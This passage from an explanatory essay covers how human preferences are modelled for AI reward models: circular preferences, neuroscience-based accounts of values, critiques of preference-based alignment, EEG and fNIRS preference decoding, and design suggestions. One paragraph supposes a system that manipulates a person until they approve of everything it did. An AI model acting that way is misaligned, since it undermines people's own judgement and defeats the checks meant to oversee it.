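| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, C over A 70% | 2.5 | No | No |

Scores can fail even when there is no circle, as the second row shows. If A beats B and B beats C, each 60 per cent of the time, then A must beat C about 69 per cent of the time under the formula.

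Circular preferences can also come from pooling different people's rankings. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers PQR from best to worst, a third QRP and a third RPQ. Each rater is consistent, but in the pooled data P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each two thirds of the time. A reward model trained on those data would fail because the raters disagree, regardless of what happens inside their brains.

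All of this follows from a record of choices, whether they came from a brain, a committee or a computer program. In practice, such failures are easy to miss. Data sets that contain each comparison only once cannot reveal the 60 per cent circle, and a researcher would need about 65 choices from each of the three pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### Ideas borrowed from neuroscience

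Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions, have looked to the brain for ideas about training. Adam Marblestone argues in the magazine Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which training signals to use. He thinks they could learn about these signals from the brain.

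Marblestone draws on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, builds a model of the world. A mostly innate steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, yet someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed. Byrnes explains this by proposing that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem, and so link learned concepts to innate responses. He suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits. One predicts valence, roughly how rewarding a thought is, and others predict reactions such as crying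 or goosebumps.

If Byrnes is right, preferences depend both on particular regions and on learned connections. Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had built detailed instructions there. But these areas also control sleep, breathing and body temperature, which could require many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to separate compartments of a learning centre, which is more direct evidence that a brain can use many training signals.

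Even if the theory is correct, it explains how people come to want things, so developers could not use it to find out what a particular person wants. Marblestone also warns that the theory may not help align a superintelligent system. Byrnes expects general intelligence to require a more brain-like architecture than language models have, but this part of the case is less convincing because language models have advanced a long way without one.

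Marblestone mentions Beren Millidge, who also links such ideas to alignment but puts less weight on innate rewards. In Millidge's account, people learn most of their values from their culture as concepts expressed in language, and the cortex then associates those concepts with good or bad feelings. The feelings can spread between concepts that people often encounter together, which could explain why political opinions with no logical connection tend to cluster. An AI system trained on human writing should therefore learn similar concepts, although it would still need further training to act on them.

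Millidge, who presents the account as speculative, claims that people do not maximise a utility function, meaning a fixed score for every outcome. The reasons are mostly about behaviour: people contradict themselves, want different things in different situations and change their values after a conversation. The neuroscience may explain this behaviour, but the behaviour would be evidence against a fixed score even if that explanation were wrong.

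Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, treats values as dependent on context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a value as an influence on decisions that rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet. The resulting "friendship-shard" makes the person more likely to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

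ErisApprentice (2024) objects in *Shard Theory* that shard theory resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning, and that these influences may make values less local in the brain. For instance, someone can decide on reflection to be a better friend without a smile to reinforce the decision. For AI, shard theory would count against giving an option a fixed score across all situations, though it would not rule out a score that depends on the situation.

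Others have suggested that the whole brain uses valence as a currency to rate both actions and predictions, and that human values reduce to valence. If so, finding out what people value is partly a problem for neuroscience. But a cigarette can have strongly positive valence for someone desperate to give up smoking, and it would be odd to say the cigarette is what they value. "Values" and "preferences" also describe patterns in the behaviour of whole people, and a quantity inside the brain may not correspond to any of those patterns.

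Even if the brain represented valence on a single scale, people's preferences might not fit a single stable score. The brain could assign each option one value at the moment of choice and a different value an hour later. Inferring a stable score from a single neural scale would be the same kind of mistake as inferring from distributed connections that no score exists.

### Whether preferences are the right target

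*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Ahmed and colleagues worry that this reduces complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the underlying view "preferentist". On this view, an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves as far as possible, or the combined preferences if it serves many people.

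They argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean. If someone picks one answer over another, we can't tell from the choice whether they found it kinder, more honest or merely shorter. They also point out that a utility function does not account for the possibility that values are incommensurable. Walasek and Brown, for example, think research and teaching are incommensurable. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, also does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

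"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by everyone affected. For example, a pupil may prefer a tutor that supplies the answers, but a good tutor helps the pupil work them out. This seems right for tutoring, but it still requires understanding preferences. People negotiating a standard will have preferences about it, and a tutor has to know which explanations a pupil finds useful. None of these arguments depends on where the brain produces preferences.

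Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to treating preferences as fixed. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, all of which can change and conflict. Like Lichtenstein and Slovic, they think people partly construct preferences when asked about them. They conclude that eliciting a preference can change it.

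In their model, a person's preferences at time *t* are a variable, θ*t*, that the AI system's actions and the design of the interaction can change. They would judge a system by how it affects a person over time, and they propose limits on what it may do. One limit, "inner coherence", caps how much conflict a system may create between the layers. Another, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person, looking back with the preferences they end up with, approve of what happened.

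A system could pass the second test by manipulating someone until they approved of everything it had done. Kanwal and Tran want separate limits on manipulation for reasons like this, but to apply them, a developer would have to measure how far the system had changed someone's preferences and decide which changes were legitimate. The paper offers a framework rather than an experiment, and no one can observe θ*t* directly.

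### Inferring preferences from brain signals

Asking people what they prefer can change their preferences, so some researchers have tried to infer preferences from brain activity instead. Most attempts use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, or functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to detect changes in blood flow near the surface of the brain.

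In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019) showed people pairs of videos of a robot arm moving along different paths. After each pair, participants saw a sometimes incorrect statement about which path was better. The researchers predicted the better path from EEG recorded during the videos and after the statement. However, they had told participants which path to treat as ideal, so the decoder detected judgements about an assigned target rather than personal taste.

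A more recent experiment asked people for their own opinions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from 10 people as they decided whether they were satisfied with computer-generated images. The best decoder was right 80.7 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied responses. The researchers excluded trials in which people changed their minds on a second rating, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

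Accuracy fell only to 75.9 per cent when the researchers left out the frontal electrodes, although that was the largest drop for any region. This might mean that information about satisfaction is spread widely across the brain, but electrical signals from a single part can also reach electrodes all over the scalp.

Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to decide when an image generator should try again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65 to 92 per cent. But this compares the final images with first attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from having more attempts. The system is designed for people who cannot easily speak or move. Even an imperfect signal could be useful to them, though a button would work better for anyone able to press one.

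Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain activity with fNIRS while people watched or controlled a robot and two simple video games. Their decoders predicted how well the task was being performed, which is again different from a personal preference. The decoders worked much better after some training on data from the person being decoded.

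Leiva, Traver and colleagues (2024) give an overview of their own and related research in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing*. They describe an experiment on predicting how pleasant images were from the fNIRS signals of 31 people. Combining signals from several people improved the predictions but averaged away individual differences, which makes this approach much less useful for learning one person's preferences than a group's.

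| Study | Signal | What the decoder predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkhorst and colleagues | EEG, 11 people | Which of two movements better matched an assigned target | 78% correct, against 92% from button presses |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG, 10 people | Whether someone was satisfied with an image | 81% correct |
| Santaniello and colleagues | fNIRS, 25 people | Whether an agent was performing well | 67% on the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms |
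| Leiva and colleagues | fNIRS, 31 people | How pleasant an image was | Under 60% correct for individuals, 65% for five people combined |

Much higher figures are suspect. The review *Ecological decoding of visual aesthetic preference with oscillatory electroencephalogram features* discusses a reported accuracy of more than 98 per cent for aesthetic enjoyment and suggests that the model may have picked up muscle activity or overfitted its data.

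In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), an artificial agent learned faster when it received extra feedback from decoders that used EEG to detect when people noticed an error. This worked even when the decoder was only moderately accurate, because random mistakes in decoding tend to average out over many trials.

But noise can also hide the fact that a single score doesn't fit. Suppose a researcher studies the person with the 60 per cent circle using an unbiased decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time. The decoder's output will match each preference in the circle only 56 per cent of the time, so the researcher would need almost three times as many choices to detect that no scores fit.

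### Separating preferences from mistakes

Leiva and colleagues also report that brain responses sometimes revealed a preference in people who said they had none, and that this preference matched the group's. They suggest that this casts doubt on the reliability of explicit reports. But these people might be right that they have no preference, since a brain response to an attractive image might instead reflect attention or familiarity.

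People sometimes choose things they do not want, because of haste, habit or false beliefs, and an AI system that learns from their choices may learn their mistakes too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could separate what people want from their mistakes. They described a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*).

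"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns preferences into actions). A woman who always orders coffee might want coffee and be good at getting what she wants. She might want tea and always choose the worst option by her own standards, or she might want nothing in particular and order coffee regardless. Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same orders.

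Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the explanation that a person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want, and always fails to get it, is about as simple as a realistic one.

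The explanation that the woman wants nothing is probably simpler than the realistic one, which has to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally but do not prove it. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply.

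Their argument covers only behaviour. Brain data might reveal the planner directly, and experiments in monkeys give some reason to hope so. A 50-microampere current in the OFC changed how much the animals valued the offers, but in a later experiment, currents of 5 to 15 microamperes made choices noisier without changing the relative value of the juices. If researchers could identify such noise in a person, they could discount some of that person's choices as errors.

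Researchers first have to decide which brain signal represents what a person wants. A signal that is stronger for coffee could represent how good coffee is, in a brain that selects the best option, or how bad it is, in a brain that selects the worst. Everyone would reject the second interpretation, but only because they make the normative, though very reasonable, assumption that people usually try to get what they want.

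Harder cases require more controversial assumptions. Brain data might show that a dieter ate a doughnut because tiredness had weakened the influence of health on the choice, but not whether eating it was a mistake. The data could help to identify such mistakes only if people first agreed that a preference someone endorses when rested should override one they act on when tired.

### Design choices that the evidence supports

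Brain research suggests some ways for developers to use scores better, but it gives them no reason to abandon scores. Records of people's choices could justify the same changes, and brain studies help mainly by indicating where a simple model is likely to fail.

Developers can make context an input to the reward model. Suppose someone prefers the cinema to staying at home 90 per cent of the time when a friend is nearby and 30 per cent of the time when alone, and the two situations are equally common. Without the friend's presence as an input, the model will predict 60 per cent, which is wrong in both situations. With that input, it can still use the Bradley-Terry formula, with a score difference of about 2.2 when the friend is nearby and −0.8 when the person is alone.

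Imaging studies suggest which kinds of context to record. Frömer and colleagues found that activity in the value areas followed a person's current goal, and Cross and colleagues found that the vmPFC signal depended on how an option compared with others of its type. Developers should add this context only where it improves predictions of new choices, because a model with enough context can fit any past behaviour and still fail to predict new choices.

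They can also represent uncertainty over rankings. One fixed score for each drink cannot capture a drifting weight for bitterness, like Ana's in the earlier example of brain damage. A model could keep several possible sets of weights, each with a probability, and update them with new evidence. An AI using the model could then ask Ana what she wants when the likely rankings differ, and bring the coffee when they agree. Ten items can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so storing a probability for every ranking would be impractical, but a few uncertain weights can generate the rankings that matter.

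Finally, developers can ask the same person the same question more than once. They cannot tell from a single answer whether the person has a weak preference, has a changing one, or made a mistake. Yu and colleagues asked people to choose 15 times from each pair, which would be too expensive for most AI training, but a developer could do it for a small sample of people and questions. Spacing out the repeated questions and varying their wording and order would also help, since people may otherwise repeat an answer they remember.

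Kanwal and Tran warn that repeated questions can themselves change preferences. Developers could check for this by adapting Voigt and colleagues' snack experiment. Raters would score the same options twice, making a choice either between the two ratings or after both. If the two sets of scores differed more when the choice came between them, the extra difference would show how much choosing had changed the raters' preferences.
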